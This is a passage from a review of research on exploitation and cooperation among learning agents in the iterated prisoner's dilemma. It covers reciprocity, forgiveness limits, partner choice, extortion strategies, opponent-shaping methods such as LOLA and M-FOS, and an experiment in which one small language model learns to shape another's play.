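A penalty for moving away from cooperative behaviour has a more lasting effect than a cooperative start. Geng and colleagues point out that their exploration bonus is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a uniformly random policy, and that another reference policy could be used instead, as developers often do when they train language models. The log-odds of defecting then settle at the reference policy's log-odds plus 2/η, so the protection depends on how the penalty compares with the 2 points gained by defecting. If the reference policy cooperates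 99% of the time and η is 1, the agent ends up defecting in only 7% of rounds, however long it trains. If η is 0.4, it defects in 60%.

An agent can also start with a belief about its partner. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) compares agents that initially expected reciprocity, expected defection, or had no particular expectation. Each played copies of itself in a game where intended moves were sometimes executed incorrectly. At a 5% error rate, the starting belief made little difference, and cooperation ranged from 79% to 89%. At 15%, agents that expected reciprocity still cooperated 71% of the time, compared with 26% for those with no particular expectation and 14% for those that expected defection. Initial beliefs thus matter most when a partner's behaviour is hard to interpret, so they would do little to protect an unconditional cooperator, whose behaviour is the easiest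 to interpret.

### Letting partners leave

A partner that always cooperates can still protect itself if it can leave. Suppose it leaves after a defection, and the agent then spends one round alone, earning nothing, before it finds another cooperator. An agent that defects at every opportunity alternates between earning 5 and 0. With γ at 0.9, this is worth about 26, less than the 30 it would get by cooperating and keeping its partner. But if a new cooperator is available immediately, the agent can defect in every round and get 50. The partner's departure deters the agent only if replacements are slow to find or less cooperative.

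Russell and colleagues work this out for a population in which two agents stay together only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise the agent draws a new partner at random. In their game a partner's cooperation is worth b, and defecting always adds c. Over an episode of two rounds, the total advantage of cooperating is

b × (variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities) − 2c

If everyone is equally cooperative, the variance is zero. A new partner is then as good as the old one, so defection does better than cooperation. This is true even if everyone cooperates unconditionally, so a newcomer could cheat one partner after another. With b=3 and c=0.1, a population in which half the agents cooperate 20% of the time and half 80% has a variance of 0.09, which gives cooperation a small advantage of 0.07. Leaving works in this population because a defector whose partner leaves may end up with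 a less cooperative one.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, the rule produced one cluster of cooperators and another of defectors. This made exploitation harder but didn't eliminate the defectors. Russell and colleagues also found that separating pairs unless both had defected worked about as well, because it keeps defectors paired with each other.

In experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, which used T=4 and R=3, each agent chose a partner based on everyone's last move, and the chosen agent could not refuse to play. Over 14 runs, exploitation increased at first. After about 2,500 episodes, the agents had learned to choose partners that had just cooperated and defect against them. Exploitation began to fall at around 5,000 episodes, as more agents learned to play tit-for-tat, and by 15,000 most encounters ended in mutual cooperation. Agents that were paired at random learned to defect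 and kept defecting for the rest of training.

While exploitation was falling, the agents that always cooperated earned more than the rest. They benefited when tit-for-tat players punished defectors, which left the punishers worse off. Agents could see only one another's last move, so a player that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself, and fewer agents chose it for the next game.

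## When defection pays against a partner that reciprocates

A reciprocator can punish a defection by defecting in later rounds. An agent that defects on tit-for-tat still gains 2 points immediately, as it would against an unconditional cooperator, but it earns less in the next round. Whether defecting increases its total reward depends on how much the agent values later rounds and how harshly the partner punishes.

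### Three plans against tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the agent's last one, so the agent always faces a partner that is about to either cooperate or defect. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses this to reduce the repeated game to a single-agent problem with those two states. The agent needs only one best move for each state, and since tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, there are only three plans to compare.

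| Plan | Agent's payoffs | Return | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | R/(1 − γ) | 3.75 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | T + γP/(1 − γ) | 5.25 | 6.5 | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | (T + γS)/(1 − γ²) | 5.21 | 7.81 | 26.3 |

Always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the condition is

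γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2

Always cooperating does at least as well as alternating if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5/(1 − γ²), or 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5. That condition is

γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3

Always cooperating has to yield at least as much as both always defecting and alternating between defection and cooperation, so the agent needs a discount factor (γ) of at least 2/3. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner’s dilemma*, solve the problem for any payoffs. With the standard payoffs, their solution is to always defect when γ is below 1/4, alternate when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate when it is above 2/3.

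In the middle range, for example at γ = 0.6, an agent that considered only the first two plans would cooperate and earn 7.5, when it could have earned 7.81. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe cooperating at every step as the best strategy against tit-for-tat. This is true for games that are unlikely to end soon, like the ones they have in mind, but not for an impatient agent.

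Whether alternating counts as exploitation depends on whether the observer discounts the payoffs. With γ at 0.6, the agent's return is 7.81, which is more than mutual cooperation would bring, and tit-for-tat's return, discounted at the same rate, is only 4.69. That meets the strong definition. But the agent gains only because it gets its 5 points first, so an observer who ignores discounting would see two players taking turns and averaging 2.5 points a round each.

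A harsher partner can deter a less patient agent. Grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, so the agent can't alternate, and the threshold falls to 1/2. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed a reciprocator that adjusts the length of its punishment. It estimates how much its partner gained by defecting, defects for enough rounds to take away more than that, and then returns to cooperation.

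In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent loses 2 points in each round of this punishment, because it can defect too and get 1 instead of 3. With γ at 0.6, the discounted loss is 1.2 after one round, 1.92 after two and 2.35 after three. The loss after three rounds exceeds the 2 points gained by defecting, so three rounds deter an agent that tit-for-tat can't. In this game, Lerer and Peysakhovich's general condition for deterrence is γ above 1/2, the same as for grim trigger.

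They also tested whether a learner would discover this. In Coins, a selfish learner paired with a fixed cooperative agent learned to take its coins. When paired with the reciprocator, the learner came to cooperate, and both earned more. They tried to repeat the experiment in a version of the video game Pong, but punishment there works only on an agent that weights distant rewards heavily, and their learning algorithm was unstable with that weighting.

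### A gain now and a slightly larger loss later

Even when cooperation is the best plan, an agent can easily miss it because defecting once lowers its return only slightly. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent defects once, then always cooperates. Its payoffs are 5, 0, 3, 3, and so on, which are worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. The agent gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 points a round later, worth 2.7 after discounting. The net loss is 0.7, or about 2% of the total return.

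The same conflict appears in the policy gradient. For an agent that cooperates with probability p in every round, whatever happened before, a slight increase in p affects its return in two ways.

The first is immediate. Cooperating costs the agent 2 points if tit-for-tat is cooperating and 1 point if it is defecting. Because tit-for-tat copies the agent, it cooperates with probability p too. The immediate part of the gradient is therefore

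−[2p + 1(1 − p)] = −(1 + p)

The second effect comes a round later, when tit-for-tat returns the cooperation. This is worth 3 points if the agent cooperates in that round (3 instead of 0) and 4 points if it defects (5 instead of 1). The delayed part is

γ[3p + 4(1 − p)] = γ(4 − p)

(In the opening round tit-for-tat cooperates anyway, so the immediate part there is −2.)

The immediate part is always negative and the delayed part is always positive. With γ at 0.9, the total is 2.6 for an agent that almost never cooperates, 1.65 for one that cooperates half the time, and 0.7 for one that almost always cooperates. An agent that followed this gradient exactly would therefore learn to cooperate from any starting point. If a learner ends up defecting against tit-for-tat at this discount factor, the cause must be its failure to pick up enough of the delayed part, not the incentives.

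An agent that captures only a fraction of the delayed effect behaves like a less patient agent. With γ at 0.9, it needs to capture at least 74% of that effect to reach full cooperation, and below 28% it learns to defect all the time. This is the credit-assignment problem. The agent has to connect a payoff of 0 in one round with its defection in the round before, even though its current move also affects that payoff.

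A Q-learning agent's initial estimates don't include the delayed effect of defection. Suppose all its estimates are 0 and its step size is 0.1. The first time it cooperates with a cooperating tit-for-tat, its estimate for cooperation rises to 0.3. The first time it defects, its estimate for defection rises to 0.5. These estimates don't yet reflect the worse situation that follows a defection, so the agent favors defecting. It then spends most rounds in mutual defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates again only after the agent cooperates by chance, so the agent is slow to learn the value of continued cooperation.

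Barnett and Burden (2022), in *Oases of Cooperation*, trained PPO and DQN agents against tit-for-tat in 100-round games with the standard payoffs. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Across many combinations of learning rate and discount factor, the agents often learned to always cooperate or always defect, and neighboring settings sometimes produced opposite results. Barnett and Burden suggest that tit-for-tat defects more often against agents that are slow to work out how it responds, and that these agents learn to defect to limit their losses. This explanation fits the Q-learning example, but they did not test it separately.

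The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate unconditionally, so training against a reciprocator doesn't teach an agent to reciprocate and can produce one that other agents exploit. When Barnett and Burden took DQN agents that had learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and trained them against each other, both quickly learned to defect.

Barnett and Burden got better results with a partner that plays tit-for-tat until a random round and then defects for good. To do well against it, an agent has to cooperate at first and stop when its partner does. The best agents chose the same move as tit-for-tat in up to 85% of sampled situations. This too depended on the settings. A PPO agent with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a γ of 0.96 learned something close to tit-for-tat, while one with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a γ of 0.95 learned a policy unrelated to it. The incentives in those two runs were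 almost identical, so the difference must have come from the learning process.

### Memory, errors and the last round

The partner needs memory to punish defection, but the agent also needs some memory for the punishment to deter it. A Q-learner that can't see any previous moves has only one state, so the value of the next round cancels out, as it did with the unconditional cooperator, and only the immediate advantage of defecting is left. It therefore learns to defect against tit-for-tat however high its discount factor is.

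A policy-gradient agent without memory can do better, because it learns from the whole return that follows a move, including the punishment, but it can't alternate. With γ at 0.6, its best option is to cooperate at random in about 83% of rounds, which earns 7.54, barely more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation and well short of the 7.81 from alternating. Garrido-Merchán concludes from results like these that a cooperation rate reported for a repeated game reflects the agent's memory and discount factor as well as its learning algorithm. If an experimenter compares two algorithms with different memories, any difference in cooperation may come from the memories rather than the algorithms.

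Errors by the partner weaken the link between a defection and its punishment. Suppose tit-for-tat plays the wrong move with probability e. If the agent has just cooperated, its partner cooperates with probability 1 − e. If it has just defected, its partner cooperates with probability e. Cooperation now improves the partner's next move by only 1 − 2e, and it remains the best plan if

2 − e ≤ 3γ(1 − 2e)

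With γ at 0.9, this holds until e reaches about 16%. Above that, the partner punishes and rewards too erratically to make steady cooperation worthwhile, even though its strategy is to reciprocate.

However, errors can also help an agent learn to defect. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against grim trigger with T=6, R=4, P=1, S=0 and a discount factor γ of 0.2. Defecting is worth more under these settings, 6.25 compared with 5.25, but the agent learned to prefer cooperation after mutual cooperation. It could defect on a cooperating grim trigger only once, because its partner never cooperated again. With a step size of 0.2, that one try raised its estimate for defecting from 0 to only about 1.2. When Usui and Ueda made grim trigger play the wrong move 1% of the time, the players sometimes returned to mutual cooperation, which gave the agent more chances to try defecting, and it learned to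 defect.

When the last round is known, tit-for-tat can't punish a defection in that round, so a patient agent does best by cooperating until then and defecting once. Defecting in the last two rounds would earn no more than steady cooperation, because tit-for-tat would punish the first defection. The reasoning that leads two rational players to defect from the start doesn't apply here, because tit-for-tat copies its partner's previous move regardless of when the game will end.

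To use this plan, the agent must know which round it is in. Barnett and Burden's agents could tell, because they saw a record of the game that filled up as they played. An agent that sees only the previous round can't tell round 100 from round 50, so it can't save its defection for the end.

### How much forgiveness is safe

A reciprocator has good reason to forgive because errors happen. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another error interrupts them, and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A player that sometimes cooperates after a defection can end this cycle, but an agent can also exploit that forgiveness.

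Suppose the partner always cooperates after cooperation, and forgives a defection with probability g. Consider a very patient agent, which cares only about its average payoff. If it alternates, it gets 5 in each round when it defects. In the next round it cooperates, and gets 3 if its partner has forgiven it and 0 if not. Its average is

(5 + 3g)/2

This is more than 3 when g exceeds 1/3. Always defecting earns 1 + 4g, which is more than 3 only when g exceeds 1/2. A partner that checked only whether constant defection earns more than 3 would therefore forgive too much.

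| Chance of forgiving (g) | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect | Partner's average under the agent's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

When g is slightly over the limit, the partner can lose much more than the agent gains. With g at 0.4, the agent gains only 0.1 points a round by alternating, but its partner loses 0.9. However, a learner may take a long time to find such a small gain.

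Less patient agents call for less forgiveness. The agent gains 2 by defecting, and loses 3 a round later only if its partner doesn't forgive. Cooperation is therefore best when 2 ≤ 3γ(1 − g), which gives a limit of

g ≤ 1 − 2/(3γ)

The partner can safely forgive about 26% of defections when the agent's discount factor γ is 0.9, but none when γ is 2/3. A partner rarely knows γ, so it has to guess how often it can safely forgive. A partner that tolerates some suspicious behaviour before it retaliates has the same problem.

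*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives a similar limit for a simpler prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. It defines a partner's degree of reciprocity, r, as how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Each time the agent cooperates, it loses c and gets back br on average, so cooperating raises its payoff if r is above c/b. For a partner that always returns cooperation and forgives defection with probability g, r is 1 − g, so the safe limit on forgiveness is 1 − c/b.

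If the benefit is twice the cost, the partner can forgive up to half of all defections without making defection pay. Under the standard payoffs it can forgive less, because the agent gives up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator but only 1 by cooperating with a defector.

### Cheating only the partners that allow it

So far the agent has faced one known partner. An agent that meets many kinds of partner can do better through selective exploitation, which means learning which kind it is facing, then defecting against those that tolerate it and cooperating with those that retaliate. An observer who only watched the agent play with tit-for-tat would think it was cooperative.

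An agent may have to defect to find out whether its partner reciprocates. Suppose some partners always cooperate, the rest play tit-for-tat, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If its partner also cooperated in the second round, the agent defects from then on, for a total discounted return of 48.2, which is 18.2 more than it would get from steady cooperation. If its partner retaliated, the agent goes back to cooperating, and its return is only 0.7 lower than from steady cooperation. Probing therefore raises the agent's average return if more than about 4% of partners always cooperate.

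If the other partners play grim trigger instead, a probe lowers the agent's payoff by 16.9 because the partner never cooperates again. Probing then raises the agent's expected payoff only if unconditional cooperators make up more than about 48% of partners. Harsh retaliators therefore protect unconditional cooperators, as long as the agent can't tell the two apart beforehand. Tit-for-tat players give them very little protection because their punishment is so mild.

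The mixture of partners in training therefore affects whether an agent learns to probe. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early large-scale example, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 others, using the standard payoffs. Despite the title, they used evolutionary and particle-swarm algorithms rather than Q-learning or policy gradients. These algorithms score complete strategies over whole matches and search for better variants. A punishment therefore counts in full however late it arrives, and the algorithm doesn't need to identify which move caused it.

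Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds in each match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The trained strategies took the top 11 places, and the best averaged 2.955 points per round. The leading strategies never defected first, but they retaliated quickly and exploited weaker strategies that tried to defect. The highest-scoring strategy won only about 48 of its 175 matches on average, while the strategy that always defects won about 162 but did not reach the top 15 by score. Harper and colleagues suggest that training may not have produced extortion, in which a player pushes its partner into accepting a smaller share of the gains, because the strategies used for training included harsh retaliators.

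A strategy that never defects first can still be dangerous to a cooperative partner. One of the trained strategies looked only at the previous round, so four probabilities describe it:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the trained strategy cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| It cooperated and its partner defected | 52% |
| It defected and its partner cooperated | 0% |
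| Both defected | 12% |

The most important row is the third, which shows that if this strategy defects and its partner still cooperates, it defects again. Against an unconditional cooperator, a single accidental defection would therefore make it defect for the rest of the match. A test without errors would miss this because the strategy would cooperate throughout.

Errors also changed which strategies did best. When each move had a 5% chance of flipping, the winner of the original tournament dropped out of the top 15. The new leader was a human-designed strategy built to cope with errors, which averaged 2.573. Two strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained with errors came next.

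In later work, agents searched for a partner's weaknesses during the game itself. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* trained agents against partners with random probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, and the agents learned to find the best reply within a single game.

An agent trained against random partners of this kind mostly learns to defect. In a simplified version, a partner cooperates with probability x after the agent cooperates and y after the agent defects, with x and y drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A very patient agent averages 3x by always cooperating, (1 + 4x + 3y)/2 by alternating and 1 + 4y by always defecting. Always defecting is best against about 78% of these partners, alternating against 14% and always cooperating against 8%, because few of them retaliate consistently enough to deter defection. An agent trained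 on them should learn that probing is usually worthwhile, whereas Harper and colleagues' collection contained many strategies against which probing lowered an agent's score.

An agent doesn't need to probe a partner if it can see the partner's past moves. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) let 32 learning agents choose partners after seeing each candidate's last one, five or ten moves. From a single move, a defecting agent could not tell an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator that had just cooperated. Retaliators' longer records included some defections, so defecting agents could pick out the unconditional cooperators, and find another when a victim started to retaliate. Mutual cooperation still became common, but it peaked only after about 100,000 rounds, whereas with one-move records it had spread within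 the first 50,000.

Telling the agents exactly who their partners were reduced cooperation more. With one-move records, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. Son and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how much each side had to learn. A defecting agent only had to learn to cheat the partner it had chosen, while a popular cooperator had to learn separately to retaliate against each agent that chose it. When the agents also had records of five or ten moves, mutual cooperation recovered to more than 50%, because they could respond to a partner's behavior and relied less on its identity.

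## When the partner is learning too

A partner that learns can stop cooperating once cooperation no longer benefits it, so an agent's gains from exploiting it may not last. But the agent can also exploit a learning partner by influencing what it learns, which is impossible with a fixed partner.

### Exploitation as a passing phase

Take two naive learners, A and B, that follow the policy gradient and have no memory of earlier rounds. A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q. Cooperating costs A 2 points when B cooperates and 1 point when B defects, so the gradient on A's log-odds of cooperating is

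−p(1 − p)(1 + q)

B's gradient is the same with p and q swapped. Both are always negative, so both players end up defecting, but not necessarily at the same time. Suppose A starts by cooperating half the time and B starts at 99%. If both follow the average gradient, the result is as follows. (The unit of time is arbitrary, since it depends on the step size.)

| Learning time | A cooperates | B cooperates | A's payoff per round | B's payoff per round |
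|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 3.97 | 1.52 |
| 50 | 1% | 98% | 4.90 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76% | 4.02 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.3% | 1% | 1.04 | 1.00 |

A soon learns to defect. B starts out strongly cooperative, so it changes slowly, as it would against a fixed cooperator. A's defections slow it further, because defecting would earn B only 1 more point a round than cooperating when A defects, compared with 2 more when A cooperates.

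Over the whole run, A averaged about 3.1 and B about 0.5, which is exploitation even under the strong definition. An observer who measured payoffs only at the end would find 1.04 and 1.00 and wrongly conclude that neither player had exploited the other.

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied pairs of Q-learners in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1996). Fujimoto and Kaneko cite this as early work in which exploitation appeared at some stage of learning, but note that it left open whether the exploitation was stable. In the later partner-choice experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, exploitation was temporary, rising for thousands of episodes before giving way to cooperation.

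### When exploitation lasts

To find out whether exploitation between two learners can be stable, Fujimoto and Kaneko built a model simple enough to solve. Player 1's strategy consists of two probabilities. It cooperates with probability x_C if player 2 has just cooperated, and x_D if player 2 has just defected. Player 2's probabilities are y_C and y_D. While the strategies stay fixed, the players' overall rates of cooperation, x and y, settle where

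x = x_D + (x_C − x_D)y and y = y_D + (y_C − y_D)x

These rates determine u, player 1's average payoff over a long game. Both players adjust their strategies slowly, so each has time to measure its average payoff accurately before making a change. Player 1 changes x_C according to

dx_C/dt = x_C(1 − x_C) ∂u/∂x_C

The other three probabilities follow equations of the same form, with player 2 using its own payoff. Each player treats the other's strategy as fixed, so both are naive learners.

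With the standard payoffs, player 1 has no reason to change when

(y_C − y_D)(4 − x) = 1 + y

The right-hand side is the immediate cost of cooperating, and the left-hand side is what player 1 gets back in the next round because player 2 responds to its cooperation. Player 2 has the same condition with the roles swapped. Many pairs of strategies satisfy both conditions, and in most of them one player cooperates more than the other. This is the most unequal stable pair:

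| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates overall | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 37.5% | 0% | 25% | 3.25 |
| Victim | 100% | 56% | 67% | 1.17 |

The victim stays in this arrangement because it can't find a better reply. If it cooperates at a rate q, the exploiter cooperates at a rate 0.375q, and the victim's average payoff is 1 + 0.5q − 0.375q². This payoff peaks at 1.17 when q = 2/3, compared with 1 if the victim always defects and 1.125 if it always cooperates.

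However, the victim is stuck only because its strategy depends solely on the exploiter's last move. If it could also remember its own last move, it could alternate between cooperating and defecting. It would then defect exactly when the exploiter might cooperate, and average 1.25.

More memory doesn't reliably protect a learner, though. *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma game* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2021) paired a learner that saw both players' last moves with one that saw only its partner's. The better-informed learner eventually earned more against a fixed partner. But when both learned together, the better-informed learner was usually exploited, because it learned to respond more generously to defection.

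Lasting exploitation is possible in the 2019 model only if T − R − P + S is positive. With the standard payoffs, the sum is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 1. Rearranged, the condition is T − R > P − S, which means that defecting gains more against a cooperator (2 points) than against a defector (1 point). The exploiter's partner mostly cooperates and the victim's partner mostly defects, so the exploiter has a stronger reason to defect and the victim gives up less by cooperating. If R rises to 4.5, the sum becomes −0.5, and the only stable outcomes are full cooperation and full defection.

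When the payoffs allow lasting exploitation, the outcome depends on the players' starting strategies. In one set of runs, Fujimoto and Kaneko set R to 3.25 and started both players with a 90% chance of cooperating after the other cooperated. Player 1 started with a 10% chance of cooperating after the other defected, and the researchers varied that starting chance for player 2.

| Player 2's initial chance of forgiving | What happened |
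|---|---|
| 10% | Both players learned to cooperate fully. |
| 25% | Player 1 began to exploit player 2 and never stopped. |
| 65% | Player 1 exploited player 2 until player 2 learned to punish it, and both ended up cooperating. |
| 70% | Player 1 exploited player 2 at first, but player 2 then punished so heavily that it became the exploiter. |

A small difference in starting strategies can therefore decide who exploits whom, and an observer who saw only the final state would have trouble explaining why one player came out ahead. Learning speed mattered less, since the same exploitative states stayed stable even when one player learned 30 times as fast as the other.

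These results come from equations with no randomness, in which each player knows exactly how a change in strategy would affect its payoff. Real learners have to estimate this effect from noisy experience, and the noise could push them out of a weakly stable arrangement. The model shows that exploitation between equals can last, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

### Extortion

In Fujimoto and Kaneko's model, neither player sets out to make the other cooperate. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can do this deliberately with a fixed strategy. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, they describe a player that enforces

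(own average − P) = χ × (partner's average − P)

however its partner plays. If χ is 2, the player always gains twice as much over mutual defection as its partner does. Press and Dyson call this extortion, and it belongs to a family known as zero-determinant strategies.

The proof that one player can fix the relationship between the two scores is short. After each round, take the player's probability of cooperating in the next round, and subtract 1 if it has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because the rounds counted as "next" are the same as those counted as "just played", except for the first and last.

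Now suppose the player chooses its probabilities so that, after every outcome, the difference is proportional to

(own payoff − P) − χ(partner's payoff − P)

Since the differences average zero, this expression must average zero too, and that is the relationship the player wanted to enforce. With the standard payoffs, χ = 2 and a scaling factor of 1/18, the calculation gives a strategy called Extort-2:

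| Last round (Extort-2's move first) | Own payoff − 1 | Partner's payoff − 1 | Expression | Divided by 18 | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1/9 | 1 − 1/9 = 8/9 |
| Cooperated, partner defected | −1 | 4 | −9 | −1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Defected, partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 6 | 1/3 | 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat comes from the same calculation with χ = 1 and a scaling factor of 1/5. It enforces equal scores instead of unequal ones.

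Against an unconditional cooperator, Extort-2 cooperates with probability 8/9 after it has cooperated and 1/3 after it has defected. Its overall rate of cooperation, c, therefore satisfies c = (8/9)c + (1/3)(1 − c), which gives c = 3/4. Extort-2 averages 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 per round, and its partner averages 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so Extort-2 gains 2.5 over mutual defection and its partner gains 1.25, which is the two-to-one ratio the strategy is designed to produce.

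The partner would do worse if it cooperated less. If it cooperated at random half the time, it would average 1.74 and Extort-2 would average 2.47. If it always defected, both would get 1. Any partner that learns to increase its own payoff therefore increases the extorter's by twice as much. This is exploitation in the strong sense, but the partner still does better than it would under mutual defection.

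A partner could fight back by refusing to cooperate until the extorter offered better terms. While it refused, the partner would earn 1.25 fewer points a round and the extorter 2.5 fewer. But refusing makes sense only if the extorter might change its strategy in response, and a naive learner assumes that it won't.

### Learning to shape a partner

Press and Dyson derived their extortion strategies mathematically. A naive learner is unlikely to discover extortion for itself, because it treats its partner's policy as fixed, and the benefit of extortion comes from changing that policy. Methods that take the partner's learning into account are called opponent shaping.

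**LOLA.** The best-known early method comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA agent works in three steps:

1. It predicts how its partner's policy will change after one naive update.
2. It calculates what its own return would be against the updated partner.
3. It changes its own policy to increase that return, taking into account that its policy also affects the partner's update.

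Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two players' policies, V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns, and η for the size of the partner's learning step. The update is

change in θ₁ ∝ ∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how the partner's policy affects the agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction of the partner's learning. Their product measures how much the agent gains by steering that learning.

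Here is a small example with the standard payoffs and no discounting. The agent returns its partner's cooperation with probability a, and always defects after a defection. The partner cooperates at a rate q, whatever the agent does. Their average payoffs are

agent: 1 + 4q − aq − aq²

partner: 1 + 4aq − q − aq²

Suppose the agent always defects (a = 0) and the partner cooperates half the time (q = 0.5). Raising a directly changes the agent's payoff at a rate of −(q + q²) = −0.75, so a naive agent keeps defecting. A LOLA agent also counts the effect on its partner's learning. Each unit of q is worth 4 points to the agent, and each unit of a raises the partner's gradient by 4 − 2q = 3. The total gradient is therefore −0.75 + 12η, which is positive if η is above 1/16.

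The agent then begins to return some cooperation, even though this lowers its immediate payoff. Once a passes 1/3, the partner's gradient becomes positive, and the partner learns to cooperate more. At that point the agent averages 2.75 and its partner only 1.08, so the agent can make its partner more cooperative without being fair. If the partner learns too slowly (η is too small), the agent won't accept a lower immediate payoff for the later benefit.

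LOLA requires its partner's policy or an estimate of it, and it accounts for only the partner's near-term learning. Later methods that build on LOLA include Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues applied to language models.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to calculate the partner's update. Its method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each step is a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma. Before each step, M-FOS chooses a policy for the agent, and afterwards the partner updates its policy as usual. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise the agent's total reward over 100 of the partner's updates. It can therefore accept low reward early on if this changes the partner's policy in a way that brings the agent more reward later.

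Lu and colleagues compared the methods using payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. Adding 3 to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged and makes the results easier to read:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 |
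| LOLA | LOLA | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 1.99 | 1.99 |

On this scale, mutual cooperation scores 2 and mutual defection scores 1. LOLA scored more than its naive partner but less than 2, so it exploited its partner only in the weak sense. The naive learner also did better with LOLA than with another naive learner. M-FOS exploited naive learners in the strong sense and left them worse off than mutual defection would have.

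Pure extortion can't push a partner below the mutual-defection payoff, because the partner could always get at least that by defecting. M-FOS pushed its partner below that payoff by exploiting the delay in the partner's learning. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion. The naive learner adjusted a little after each game, but too slowly to keep up with the switches. When Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS a partner that could see its next policy and work out a near-perfect reply, M-FOS learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged 2.29.

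Foerster and colleagues had tried to exploit LOLA with a version of LOLA that looked one level deeper. It gained nothing, which they took as a sign that LOLA might be hard to exploit. M-FOS did exploit LOLA when researchers trained it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered policies, and it reached the 2.27 in the table. When they trained it with PPO instead, M-FOS and LOLA each scored about 2.

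**Learning-aware policy gradients.** A real partner usually learns from a batch of games at once, which makes its learning harder to influence. In a batch of 100 games, a move in one game has only about a hundredth of the effect on the partner's update that it would have if the partner learned from that game alone. But the partner then uses the updated policy in all 100 games, so the small change has 100 times as many chances to increase the agent's reward. An agent that credits each move only with later rewards in the same game will miss nearly all of this benefit.

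*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives COALA-PG, an update that credits each move with the later returns from every game in the batch. An agent trained this way against naive learners defected little at first, which encouraged them to cooperate, and exploited them towards the end. The same neural network trained with the M-FOS update defected from the start and earned less. The M-FOS update gives the current game so much weight that the reward for shaping the partner has little effect on training.

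### A language model that shapes another

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could shape another. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and each move was a single token, "C" or "D". The payoffs were T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0.

The naive learner saw a description of the game and the last round's moves, and updated with PPO after every 20-round game. The shaper played five such games in a row against the same partner and updated only after the fifth, so it could learn from how its partner changed between games. It also saw a running count of each outcome, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". This count replaces the memory used in an earlier method, Shaper, which carried over a recurrent neural network's memory from one game to the next.

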